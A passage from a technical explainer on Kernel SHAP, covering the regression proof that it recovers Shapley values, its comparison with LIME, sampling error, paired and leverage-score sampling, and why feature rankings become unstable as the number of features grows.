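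Now take any set $T$ that contains neither player and compare $T \cup \{i\}$ with $T \cup \{j\}$. They have the same size and so the same weight. Their fitted values differ by $\phi_i - \phi_j$, and their actual values differ by $v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})$. If the weighted errors balance, these two differences must agree on average over all $T$:

$$\frac{d-1}{d}\,(\phi_i - \phi_j) = \sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} w(|T|+1)\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\})\bigr].$$

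Inserting the simpler form of the kernel gives

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\})}{\binom{d-2}{|T|}}.$$

The difference between the coefficients of $i$ and $j$ is the average change in output when $i$ replaces $j$ in a coalition, with every coalition size weighted equally.

The last step is to show that Shapley values have the same gaps. In the Shapley formula for $\phi_i$, the other players already known are either some set $T$ without $j$, or $T$ together with $j$. Subtracting the formula for $\phi_j$ cancels every term in which both players or neither are present. What remains is $v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\})$, multiplied by the sum of two Shapley weights:

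$$\frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!} + \frac{(|T|+1)!\,(d-|T|-2)!}{d!} = \frac{1}{(d-1)\binom{d-2}{|T|}}.$$

This is the same factor as in the regression, so the difference between any two players' Shapley values equals the difference between their regression coefficients. The Shapley values and the coefficients also both sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so they are identical.

The example confirms this for $x_3$ and $x_1$. Having $x_3$ instead of $x_1$ raises the output by 3 when no other feature is known, and also by 3, from 0 to 3, when $x_2$ is known. The average increase is 3, which equals the difference between their Shapley values, 7 − 4. The formula also shows that when two players' values are both positive, their order depends only on the coalitions that contain one and not the other.

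Van Batenburg's (2025) thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a longer proof with matrices. The proof uses the constraints to eliminate one coefficient, solves the remaining regression, and checks case by case that each $v(S)$ enters with its Shapley weight. Van Batenburg also finds a gap in Lundberg and Lee's own proof. Lundberg and Lee give the empty and full coalitions a finite weight, solve the regression, and let the weight go to infinity. This assumes that the limit of the solutions is the solution of the limiting problem, which isn't true in general and needs its own argument. The result still holds, because imposing the constraints from the start avoids the gap, and Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the version with very large weights also leads to the Shapley values.

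### Very small and very large coalitions

Four players are enough to show which coalitions the kernel favours:

| Coalition size | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |

A pair has half the weight of a single player or a triple because the proof treats coalition sizes equally. For two given players $i$ and $j$, only one coalition of size 1 and one of size 3 contain $i$ but not $j$, while two pairs do, so the two pairs split the weight that one coalition gets at the other sizes.

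The differences grow quickly. With ten players, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 1/10, while a coalition of five has a weight of 1/700. The 20 coalitions of size one or nine are about 2 percent of the 1,022 in the regression but have about 39 percent of the weight. The middle sizes are still not negligible, because they contain many more coalitions. The 252 coalitions of five together have 0.36 times the total weight of the coalitions of size one.

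The kernel is also symmetric, meaning that a coalition has the same weight as its complement, which contains all the players it leaves out. So the regression gives equal weight to the model's output when only one feature is present and its output when only that feature is missing.

### Where the regression came from

Charnes, Golany and colleagues (1988) showed in *Extremal Principle Solutions of Games in Characteristic Function Form* that the Shapley value is the solution of a constrained least-squares problem. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, later arrived at the kernel independently while looking for a connection between Shapley values and an explanation method called LIME. They acknowledge the earlier result in a footnote to their 2017 paper.

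LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in 2016, also explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the outputs of a complex one. It switches features on and off, gives more weight to versions that resemble the actual row, and minimises

$$L(f, g, \pi) + \Omega(g).$$

Here $g$ is the simple model, $L$ is its error under the weights $\pi$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. When $g$ is linear, the explanation has the same additive form as a Shapley explanation. Lundberg and Lee found that the coefficients are Shapley values when $L$ is squared error, $\pi$ is the Shapley kernel and there is no penalty. They were guided by the observation that the Shapley formula is a difference of means, and a mean is the number that fits a set of data with the smallest squared error.

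LIME's usual weights are a matter of judgement, and they give different results from Kernel SHAP's. In the three-feature example, halving the weight for every missing feature and imposing no constraints gives coefficients of 5.33, 5.33 and 8.33, and a fitted output of 11.89 for the actual row instead of 15. Rows close to the actual one count most, so the large drop from removing any single feature dominates the fit. According to Aas and colleagues, the difference is that LIME compares a prediction with an average over similar cases, while Shapley values compare it with the average over everyone.

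In 2016, Lundberg and Lee compared LIME with the Shapley kernel on two decision trees, explaining a single input for each. For a tree that used 3 of 100 features, the two methods gave effects of noticeably different sizes. For a tree that used all ten of its features, some effects had opposite signs under the two methods. Lundberg and Lee attribute these differences to the kernel, but they ran LIME with its standard software, so other settings may have contributed. Two trees also don't show how common such reversals are.

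In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with human judgement. They described to 30 people a sickness score that was 5 for a fever or a cough alone, 2 for both together, and 0 for neither, and asked how much each symptom contributed to a score of 2. The answers agreed much better with SHAP, which gives each symptom 1, than with LIME. This is weaker support than it seems, because the participants had to divide the score among the symptoms, which Shapley values do by definition but LIME isn't guaranteed to do.

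### The procedure from start to finish

With the marginal value function, which Kernel SHAP normally uses, one explanation takes seven steps.

1. Choose the players, which can be single features or groups.
2. Choose $K$ rows of background data.
3. Run the model on the actual row to get $v(N)$, and on all background rows to get their mean output, $v(\emptyset)$.
4. Choose the coalitions. If the coalition budget (the number of coalitions the analyst can afford to evaluate) covers all $2^d - 2$ of them, use them all with their kernel weights. Otherwise draw a sample. Pick a size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/(s(d-s))$, then a random coalition of that size.
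5. For each coalition, fill in the missing features from each background row in turn, run the model, and average the $K$ outputs.
6. Solve the regression under the two constraints.
7. Report $\phi_0$ and the coefficients, together with the players, the background data and the number of coalitions, since a reader needs all three to interpret the ranking.

The probabilities in step 4 already include the kernel, so multiplying by it again would count it twice. Sampled coalitions therefore enter the regression with equal weight, or with a weight equal to the number of times they were drawn. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that drawing from the kernel is equivalent in expectation to drawing coalitions uniformly and then weighting them by the kernel. But with ten players, only about one in fifty uniform draws would give a coalition of size one or nine, the sizes with the most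 weight.

Almost all of the computing time usually goes into step 5. The regression itself is cheap once those outputs are available, and part of it carries over between predictions. In matrix form, the solution is

$$\phi = (Z^\top W Z)^{-1} Z^\top W\, v = R\,v,$$

where $Z$ lists the chosen coalitions as rows of zeros and ones (with a leading 1 for $\phi_0$), $W$ contains their weights, and $v$ contains their values. For the empty and full coalitions, $W$ contains the large constant $C$. The matrix $R$ does not depend on the row being explained. As Jullum and colleagues note, an analyst can calculate it once and apply it to any number of predictions that use the same coalitions.

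Sampling makes the method usable with many players. Van Batenburg estimates that computing a single exact Shapley value for an image classifier's prediction on a picture of a guitar would take at least 300 years. The approximation took about ten minutes for the whole figure.

### What is exact and what is estimated

A regression over all coalitions gives the same Shapley values as the formula for the same coalition values, and both methods need the same number of those values. The regression has an advantage when the analyst can evaluate only some coalitions, because each one helps estimate all the coefficients at once. Lundberg and Lee found that this took fewer model runs than sampling the Shapley formula separately for each feature.

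The coalition values may be estimates, except for the prediction $v(N)$, which is always exact because no feature is missing. Any error in the other values carries over into the Shapley values, whether it comes from the choice of background rows or from estimating how the features depend on each other. If the value for $x_1$ and $x_2$ together is 0.6 too high in the example, both features' Shapley values rise by 0.1 and that of $x_3$ falls by 0.2. Evaluating more coalitions will not correct a bias that the background data introduced into all of their values.

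Some software settings can also produce values that are not Shapley values. The proof requires a regression without a penalty, but according to Covert and Lee, the SHAP software also allows penalties, including one that sets small coefficients to exactly zero. A penalty can reduce noise when there are many features and few coalitions, but a feature with a reported value of zero may then have a small nonzero Shapley value.

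When the regression uses only a sample of coalitions, its coefficients are estimates even if every $v(S)$ is exact. Suppose that in the example the sample contains only $x_1$, $x_3$ and their complements, each once. The objective then reduces to

$$\bigl[a^2 + (12-a)^2\bigr] + \bigl[(c-3)^2 + (15-c)^2\bigr].$$

The solution is $a = 6$ and $c = 9$, and the constraint leaves $b = 0$. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ play identical roles in the model, but $x_1$ gets 6 and $x_2$ gets 0. The three values still sum to 15, as they would for any sample, so checking that an explanation adds up to the prediction cannot reveal this error.

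## How accurate is Kernel SHAP when it samples only some coalitions?

Kernel SHAP's coefficients approach the exact Shapley values as it samples more coalitions, but a small sample can put the players in the wrong order. The number of coalitions needed depends mostly on how strongly the players interact, though how the software draws and weights the coalitions also makes a large difference. To isolate the sampling error, we assume that the model, row, value function and players are fixed and that every evaluated $v(S)$ is exact.

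### Drawing coalitions from the kernel

Sampled coalitions enter the regression with equal weight, because the sampling probabilities $p(S)$ already contain the kernel. With those probabilities, the weighted sum that the full regression minimises is proportional to the expected squared error of one random draw, which a plain average over $m$ draws estimates:

$$\sum_{S} p(S)\,e(S)^2 \;\approx\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} e(S_k)^2.$$

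Here $e(S)$ is the difference between $v(S)$ and the fitted value. The model needs to evaluate each coalition only once, however often it is sampled.

With ten players, each draw has a 0.0196 probability of selecting a given single-player coalition and a 0.00028 probability of selecting a given five-player coalition. A sample of 100 draws will therefore contain about two copies of each single-player coalition but only about seven of the 252 five-player coalitions.

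### Small bias, large variance

An estimate can be wrong because it is off on average (bias) or because it varies from sample to sample (variance). The running example, $12x_1x_2x_3 + 3x_3$ with exact values of 4, 4 and 7, shows the difference. Suppose that the budget covers two coalitions and their complements. There are three such samples, all equally likely:

| Coalitions in the sample | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
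|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2,3}, {2}, {1,3} | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| {1}, {2,3}, {3}, {1,2} | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| {2}, {1,3}, {3}, {1,2} | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The average is exactly right, so there is no bias, yet no single sample comes close. An analyst normally sees just one sample.

Covert and Lee found the same pattern in real data. When they explained one prediction from a census income dataset 250 times, almost all of the error was variance. They then explained 100 predictions from each of three datasets, using 256 samples per explanation. Kernel SHAP's mean bias rounded to 0.0000 in all three.

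They could not prove that the bias is zero. The regression solution combines two quantities from the sample: how often each player and each pair of players appear, and the average output of the coalitions that contain each player. The solution multiplies the second quantity by the inverse of the first, which makes its expected value hard to derive. But the kernel already determines how often players should appear, so Covert and Lee proposed a variant that uses those known frequencies and estimates only the outputs. This variant is provably unbiased, but it is much less accurate:

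| Variance with 256 samples | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| Unbiased variant | 0.0208 | 0.0125 | 0.2561 |

A model that returns $12x_3$ shows why. With the first sample in the earlier table, ordinary Kernel SHAP gives the correct values 0, 0 and 12. The unbiased variant gives 1, 1 and 10, so it credits two features that the model doesn't use. In that sample, $x_3$ appears in two of the four coalitions, the share expected under the kernel, but always with another feature, which raises the average output for that other feature. Ordinary Kernel SHAP corrects for which features happened to appear together, but the unbiased variant does not.

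Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) show in *Shapley Values* that sampled Kernel SHAP is not unbiased, though only on a technicality. A random sample of any size may contain too few different coalitions to determine the coefficients, which leaves the estimate undefined. With three players and ten random pairs of complementary coalitions, this happens once in 19,683 samples, so effort is better spent on variance.

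### Halving the error takes four times as many coalitions

For the unbiased variant, Covert and Lee proved that the variance falls in proportion to the number of samples. They could only observe this for ordinary Kernel SHAP, and Mayer and Wüthrich later supplied the proof. For large samples, the estimates follow a normal distribution around the exact values:

$$\sqrt{m}\,(\hat\phi - \phi) \;\to\; \mathcal N\bigl(0,\; J^{-1} H J^{-1}\bigr).$$

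The matrix $J$ depends only on the kernel and the number of players. The matrix $H$ also contains the squared errors that the exact Shapley values leave in the full regression. A regression that includes every coalition returns the exact Shapley values despite these errors, but when only some coalitions are sampled, the errors determine how noisy the estimate is. If $v$ is exactly additive, the errors are zero, and the estimate is exact once the sample determines all the coefficients.

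Mayer and Wüthrich checked the formula on a non-additive function of four players, with 1,000 repetitions at each of five sample sizes from 256 to 65,536. The predicted standard deviations matched the observed ones even at 256. Four players form only 14 coalitions besides the empty and the full one, so a sample of 256 draws almost certainly contains all of them. The error then comes entirely from drawing some coalitions too often, and evaluating each coalition once and using the kernel weights would have eliminated it.

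Covert and Lee suggest sampling coalitions until the largest standard deviation among the estimates falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1 percent, of the gap between the highest and lowest estimated values. The software can estimate the standard deviation during sampling by comparing results from separate batches of coalitions. Because the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of coalitions, reducing it from 4 percent of the gap to 1 percent takes about 16 times as many coalitions in total. In their tests, such forecasts were somewhat too high early on and improved as the sample grew. The rule limits error relative to the whole range of values, so two players with nearly equal values can still be ranked in the wrong order when the calculation stops.

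### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Paired sampling adds the complement of every coalition that it draws. Covert and Lee compared it with independent draws on 100 predictions from each of four datasets, the fourth being a model that classifies breast cancers from the activity of 100 genes. The table gives the number of samples that each method needed for equal accuracy, as a multiple of what Kernel SHAP with pairing needed:

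| Method | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased variant | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased variant, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Kernel SHAP | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Kernel SHAP, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Covert and Lee report an average ninefold speed-up for Kernel SHAP. Their pseudocode counts a pair of coalitions as one sample, although each pair requires two evaluations. If their experiments counted samples the same way, the speed-up per evaluated coalition is about 4.5 times, still more than most later refinements have achieved.

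To see what pairing does, compare two models on a row of ones with a baseline of zeros:

- the two-way model, $12x_1x_2 + 3x_3$, with exact Shapley values of 6, 6 and 3
- the three-way model, $12x_1x_2x_3 + 3x_3$, with exact Shapley values of 4, 4 and 7

The two models' coalition values differ only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are known and $x_3$ is missing. In that case, the two-way model returns 12 and the three-way model returns 0.

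Now suppose that the sample consists of {1} with its complement {2,3}, and {2} with its complement {1,3}. Both models return 0, 3, 0 and 3 for these coalitions, so the regression minimises the same expression for both:

$$\bigl[a^2 + (12-a)^2\bigr] + \bigl[b^2 + (12-b)^2\bigr].$$

The solution is $a = b = 6$, which leaves 3 for $x_3$ because the values must sum to 15. These values are exactly right for the two-way model, but for the three-way model they rank $x_3$ last when it should be first. No weighting of these four coalitions could be right for both models, because the data are the same for both. Only evaluating {1,2} would distinguish them.

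Without pairing, Kernel SHAP can give incorrect values even for the two-way model, where the correct values are 6, 6 and 3. If the sample contains only the three single-player coalitions, the regression gives 4, 4 and 7. If it contains only the three two-player coalitions, the regression gives 8, 8 and −1. Single-player coalitions leave out the joint effect of $x_1$ and $x_2$, while two-player coalitions overstate what each feature contributes to it. These errors are equal and opposite, so averaging the two solutions gives the correct values.

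### Why pairing works for two-player effects

The constraint on the total ties a coalition's fitted value to that of its complement. With $v(\emptyset) = 0$, the best fit for a pair alone makes the coefficients in $S$ add up to

$$t(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(S) + v(N) - v(N \setminus S)\bigr].$$

This is the midpoint between what $S$ adds when its members come first and what it adds when they come last. If the midpoints are additive, so that each coalition's midpoint is the sum of its members' separate midpoints, the coefficients can match all of them, though the fitted values for individual coalitions may be wrong.

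A joint effect of 12 between two players passes this test. Either player adds 0 when it comes first and 12 when it comes last, so its midpoint is 6. The two together always add 12, which equals 6 + 6. A joint effect of 12 among three players fails the test. One player has a midpoint of 6, but so does a pair, since a pair also adds 0 when it comes first and 12 when it comes last. To be additive, the midpoints would have to be 4 for one player and 8 for a pair.

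Mayer and Wüthrich proved in general that if $v$ contains only individual effects and joint effects of two players, paired Kernel SHAP gives the exact Shapley values once its sample determines all the coefficients. For $d$ players, this requires $d-1$ suitably different coalitions and their complements. With 20 players, that is 38 coalitions, plus the empty and full ones, instead of more than a million.

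This condition holds under the marginal value function for any model that is a sum of terms with at most two features each, such as a boosted model whose trees each use at most two features. The conditional value function can create joint effects among more than two players even when the model is linear, because the information a known feature gives about a missing one depends on which other features are known.

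Mayer and Wüthrich also suggest testing whether $v$ has joint effects of more than two players by checking whether every suitable set of $d-1$ pairs gives the same answer. The three-way model fails this test because its three samples give three different answers. If all the samples agree, the Shapley values are right, which is usually what matters. But $v$ can still have joint effects of more than two players, contrary to what Mayer and Wüthrich conclude. For example, suppose there are four players and $v$ is 1 for coalitions of odd size and 0 for those of even size. Each coalition then has the same value as its complement, so every sample gives the correct Shapley values, which are all zero, even though $v$ has joint effects of up to four players.

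They also proved that, for large samples, $m$ pairs of coalitions never give a higher variance than $m$ single coalitions, but the pairs need twice as many evaluations. With the same number of evaluations, pairing helps when the regression's errors for a coalition and its complement tend to have the same sign, as they do in the three-way model. In the worst case, the errors are exactly opposite and the complement adds no information, so pairing wastes half of the evaluations. The experiments above suggest that real models are seldom like this.

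Even with pairing, sampling error from one group of players can affect the estimates for others. In a five-player example by Mayer and Wüthrich, the first two players have only a joint effect with each other and don't interact with the other three. The first player's exact value is −0.8153, but paired Kernel SHAP gave −0.8593 after 100 draws because of noise from the more complicated part of the function, which involves the other three players. Permutation sampling, which adds the players one at a time in a random order and then in reverse, gave the exact values for the first two players after one such pair of orders.

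That is an argument for permutation sampling when a model splits into separate parts. Otherwise, the comparison depends on whether accuracy is measured per draw or per evaluation. In Mayer and Wüthrich's example with ten players, permutation sampling had clearly lower variance per draw, but each of its draws takes about 20 evaluations, while a pair of coalitions takes two. Paired Kernel SHAP was more accurate per evaluation.

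### Removing the noise from the weights

The five-player example suggests that sampling can also cause errors in the weights. Five players form only 30 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, and 100 random pairs would most likely include them all. If so, the error came from weighting each coalition by the number of times it was drawn, not from missing coalitions.

Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, replaced these random counts with the count to expect for a coalition that is in the sample. After $L$ draws, a coalition with probability $p$ has turned up $Lp$ times on average, and it has turned up at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^L$. Its expected count, given that it turned up at all, is therefore proportional to

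$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^L}.$$

With ten players and 100 draws, this gives a one-player coalition about 2.2 times the weight of a five-player coalition, whereas the kernel would give it 70 times the weight. The ratio is smaller because the sample contains most of the one-player coalitions but few of the five-player ones, so each sampled five-player coalition has to represent many that are absent. Olsen and Jullum found that using the kernel weights without this correction works poorly unless the sample includes nearly every coalition. For paired sampling, the denominator becomes $1-(1-2p)^{L/2}$.

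Olsen and Jullum combined the corrected weights with a scheme from the SHAP software for Python, which starts with the smallest and largest coalitions. The scheme includes all coalitions of a given size when the budget is large enough that random sampling would be expected to find them, and draws the rest at random. With ten players and a budget of 100, it includes all 20 coalitions of size one or nine and samples the other 80. It includes all coalitions of size two or eight once the budget reaches 268, and the error drops sharply at that point. Olsen and Jullum also noticed that version 0.46.0 of the software did not pair coalitions containing exactly half of the players. They could not tell whether this was deliberate, but pairing these coalitions improved the accuracy.

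They tested the methods on conditional Shapley values, with exact values from all coalitions for comparison. One test used a boosted-tree model with ten simulated features, another a linear model with 20, and a third a random forest that predicts the quality of red wines from 11 measurements. The combined method matched the accuracy of the others with far fewer coalitions:

| Compared with | Reduction in coalitions |
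|---|---|
| Independent draws, weighted by count | 50 to 95 percent |
| Paired draws, weighted by count | 25 to 50 percent |
| The SHAP software's scheme | 5 to 50 percent |

For the boosted-tree model, the corrected weights gave what Olsen and Jullum consider satisfactory accuracy with about 100 to 500 of the 1,024 coalitions. The methods that weight by count needed almost all 1,024 when the features had a correlation of 0.9. The number of coalitions needed also depends heavily on the value function. For the linear model, independent features would have made the value function additive and the estimation trivial, but correlated features required between 2,000 and 300,000 coalitions, and more as the correlation rose.

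The correction requires no extra model evaluations. It changes only the regression, so it also applies to marginal values, although Olsen and Jullum did not test it on those. Jullum and colleagues describe the correction as part of the *shapr* package. It has no theoretical guarantee yet, and Olsen and Jullum leave open whether better weights exist.

### Giving every coalition size the same chance

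*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) changes the sampling probabilities instead. Drawing from the kernel has not been shown to be the best way to sample a regression, although it is intuitive. The standard method in statistics is to draw each observation in proportion to its leverage score, which measures how strongly the observation's fitted value depends on its own outcome.

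Calculating leverage scores normally requires the full table of observations, which here has about $2^d$ rows. Musco and Witter proved that for the Shapley regression the score of a coalition of size $s$ is simply

$$\ell(S) = \frac{1}{\binom{d}{s}}.$$

Leverage SHAP therefore picks a size from 1 to $d-1$ with equal probability, then a random coalition of that size. With ten players, coalitions of one or nine make up 22 percent of the draws, compared with 39 percent when sampling follows the kernel, and coalitions of five make up 11 percent instead of 7. To correct for this change, the regression weights each coalition by its kernel weight divided by its sampling probability. This ratio is proportional to $1/(s(d-s))$ for a coalition of size $s$. Leverage SHAP also pairs the coalitions and avoids drawing any coalition twice.

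The method comes with a guarantee for a limited budget, where earlier theory had only covered samples that grow without end. With probability $1-\delta$, the estimate's total squared error over all coalitions is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the smallest possible, if the number of evaluations is of the order

$$d\log(d/\delta) + \frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta}.$$

For fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, this grows only slightly faster than the number of players. Musco and Witter report that Tyler Chen and colleagues have since proved similar guarantees for Kernel SHAP.

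The guarantee is about the fit of the regression, and a good fit does not ensure a correct ranking. In the three-way model, an even split of 5, 5 and 5 contains no ranking, but its total squared error is only 5 percent larger than that of the exact values. The error for the reversed values 6, 6 and 3 is 20 percent larger, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 would allow that reversal. When even the best additive model fits badly, a small relative difference in fit can accompany a large difference in the Shapley values. Musco and Witter also bound the error of the values themselves, and this bound grows as the additive model's fit worsens. In their experiments, all of the regression methods also became less accurate as the fit worsened.

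They tested the methods on eight datasets from the SHAP software. The models were boosted trees, for which a specialised algorithm can calculate the exact Shapley values. The table shows the mean squared error relative to the squared size of the exact values, over 100 runs with a budget of ten coalitions per player. It leaves out the smallest dataset, where the budget covered every coalition.

| Dataset | Basic Kernel SHAP | SHAP software's version | Leverage SHAP |
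|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| Diabetes | 0.059 | 0.0079 | 0.0023 |
| Adult | 0.060 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
| Correlated | 0.047 | 0.0117 | 0.0066 |
| Independent | 0.027 | 0.0051 | 0.0026 |
| NHANES | 0.054 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

Musco and Witter report that their method reduces squared error by about 50 percent compared with the SHAP software, so the typical error falls by about 30 percent. On the Communities data, the typical error was about 34 percent of the size of the exact values with basic Kernel SHAP, about 15 percent with the SHAP software, and about 12 percent with their method.

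Most of the improvement over basic Kernel SHAP comes from techniques the SHAP software already used. Musco and Witter switched off one component of their method at a time and found that pairing alone cut the squared error by a factor of about four or more. Avoiding repeated coalitions typically halved the error when there were few players and made little difference when there were many.

The trees in these models had a depth of at most four. Under the marginal value function, such a model has no interactions among more than four features, so the tests provide little evidence of how accurate Kernel SHAP is for models with more complicated interactions, such as large neural networks.

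### Fitting more than one number per player

All of these methods still fit an additive model, and their remaining error comes from joint effects that an additive model can't represent. Several estimators from 2025 and 2026 fit a more flexible function to the sampled coalitions and then calculate that function's Shapley values.

The difficulty is that the flexible function may be wrong. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, deal with this by using linearity. For any fitted function $g$,

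$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(g) + \phi_i(v - g).$$

One method chooses a function $g$ whose Shapley values are easy to calculate exactly and uses the sample to estimate only the Shapley values of the remainder, $v - g$. If $g$ is close to $v$, the remainder's Shapley values are small, and so is their sampling error.

Suppose that in the running example the true model is the three-way model but $g$ is the two-way model. The first term is then 6, 6 and 3. The difference $v - g$ is zero for every coalition except {1,2}, where it is −12, and its Shapley values are −2, −2 and 4. Adding the two terms gives the correct 4, 4 and 7. If the sample used for the correction doesn't include {1,2}, the estimate stays at 6, 6 and 3. If it does, the method scales up the difference to compensate for samples that miss {1,2}. The estimates are therefore right on average, but the correction in any one of them can be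 too large.

To be right on average, the method must also fit $g$ and estimate the correction on different coalitions. Witter and colleagues split the sample into parts and use each part once to estimate the correction. With a linear $g$ and the same coalitions for both steps, the correction is zero and the method is identical to Leverage SHAP.

Their most accurate version uses boosted trees for $g$. Across eight datasets, they report average squared errors up to 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and up to 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. These largest gains depend on the trees learning $v$ well. With small budgets, the tree version was less accurate than ordinary Kernel SHAP. Witter and colleagues describe the opposite pattern for Proxy SPEX, which also fits boosted trees but makes no correction afterwards. It was more accurate than Kernel SHAP with up to about five coalitions per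 player and less accurate with larger budgets.

*PolySHAP* (2026) keeps the regression but adds terms for players acting together. The larger regression still recovers the exact Shapley values when it includes every coalition. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) explains this geometrically. The Shapley values are a projection of $v$ onto the additive functions, and PolySHAP first projects $v$ onto a larger space that contains those functions. In the experiments in *PolySHAP*, the estimates were more accurate than those of Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling. Since pairing already removes the error from two-player effects, the gain over paired Kernel SHAP probably comes from terms for three or more players. But with 20 players there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so a regression with a term for each player, pair and triple has 1,350 coefficients and needs at least about that many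 coalitions to have a unique solution.

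## What happens to the estimates and the ranking as the number of features or groups grows?

As the number of players (features or groups) grows, the same number of sampled coalitions covers a smaller fraction of the possible coalitions, and the players' values usually lie closer together. Both changes make sampling noise more likely to reorder the ranking, and the smaller gaps can have this effect even when the noise stays the same. Software defaults also cause sudden changes at particular numbers of features. Estimation works the same way whether a player is a single feature or a group, so thirty groups have as many coalitions as thirty features.

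### The same budget over more coalitions

The number of coalitions doubles with every new player, but the Shapley kernel's preference for very small and very large coalitions weakens slowly. With $d$ players, the share of draws that have size 1 or $d-1$ is

$$\frac{d}{(d-1)\,H_{d-1}}, \qquad H_{d-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1}.$$

| Players | Coalitions besides the empty and full ones | Draws of size 1 or $d-1$ | Draws that separate two given players |
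|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 73% | 55% |
| 10 | 1,022 | 39% | 35% |
| 12 | 4,094 | 36% | 33% |
| 20 | 1,048,574 | 30% | 28% |
| 30 | 1,073,741,822 | 26% | 25% |
| 100 | about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 20% | 19% |

A draw separates two players if the coalition contains one of them but not the other. Only such coalitions determine the difference between the two players' Shapley values, so the last column, the share of draws that separate a given pair, bears most directly on the ranking. This share equals $1/H_{d-1}$, which falls very slowly as $d$ grows. Going from 10 players to 100 roughly halves it, although the number of coalitions grows by a factor of about $10^{27}$.

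Kernel SHAP samples mid-sized coalitions much more sparsely than very small or very large ones. With 30 players and 2,000 draws, each single-player coalition is drawn about nine times, while only about 34 draws fall on the 155 million coalitions of size 15. This does little harm if players affect the output mostly individually or in pairs, but if the output depends on many players jointly, most of the evidence about that dependence is missing.

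### Adding features that the model ignores

In the running example, $12x_1x_2x_3 + 3x_3$, we can change only the number of features by adding columns that the model does not use. With the same baseline of zeros, the exact values stay at 4, 4 and 7, and every extra feature gets 0. Any change in the estimates is therefore sampling error.

For paired sampling with $m$ pairs, each weighted by how often it was drawn, the large-sample formula of Mayer and Wüthrich gives a standard error for the difference between $x_3$ and $x_1$ of

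$$4\sqrt{H_{d-1}/m}.$$

The factor $H_{d-1}$ comes from the separating draws. Only these draws add noise to this comparison, and they make up a share $1/H_{d-1}$ of the pairs, which divides the variance by $H_{d-1}$. But the regression divides by the same share to recover the difference, which multiplies the variance by $H_{d-1}^2$ and leaves a net factor of $H_{d-1}$.

| Players | Standard error of the difference with 1,000 pairs |
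|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.29 |

The true difference is 3, so $x_3$ stays safely ahead even with 97 useless columns. Adding players alone adds fairly little noise in this model. The result would be different if the new features had joint effects, because those would add to the variation that an additive regression does not fit.

### Why rankings fail before magnitudes do

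Whether two players swap places depends on how far apart their values are compared with the noise in their difference. If the estimates are unbiased and roughly normal, and both values are positive, the chance of a swap is about

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The standard error has to be that of the difference. Error bars on the two separate values are not enough, because Kernel SHAP estimates all values from the same coalitions and forces them to add up to a fixed total, so their errors are related.

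As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the attributions are spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.35 and that the standard error of every difference is 0.02. Only the number of players changes:

| Players | Gap between neighbours | Chance that two neighbours swap | Expected number of swapped neighbours | True leader still ranks first | Expected Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | below 0.0001% | 0.0 | nearly 100% | 1.00 |
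| 11 | 0.03 | 7% | 0.7 | 93% | 0.98 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 16% | 2.4 | 83% | 0.95 |
| 31 | 0.01 | 31% | 9.3 | 61% | 0.93 |

The individual values are equally accurate in every row, so checking their magnitudes would not reveal that with 31 players the wrong feature comes first in about two runs out of five. Kendall's τ, the measure of rank agreement used earlier, also barely reflects these errors, because it counts all 465 pairs of players and most pairs have values too far apart to swap.

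Sampling many more coalitions can make up for narrower gaps. To bring the 31-player swap chance down to the 7 percent of the 11-player case, the standard error must fall to a third of its value, which takes nine times as many coalitions. In general, if the players stay evenly spread over the same range, the number of coalitions must grow with the square of the number of gaps to keep the order of neighbours equally reliable. If the noise itself also increases, even more coalitions are needed.

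Real attributions are often less even. If three features account for most of a prediction and forty others share the rest, adding more small features crowds the bottom of the list but leaves the top three in place. The number of features is then a poor guide to whether the leading ones are reliable, and much worse than the gaps between attributions around the ranks that matter to the reader.

### Default settings create thresholds

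Most users never choose a coalition budget. The documentation of the SHAP package for Python gives its default as

$$2 \times \text{number of columns} + 2048.$$

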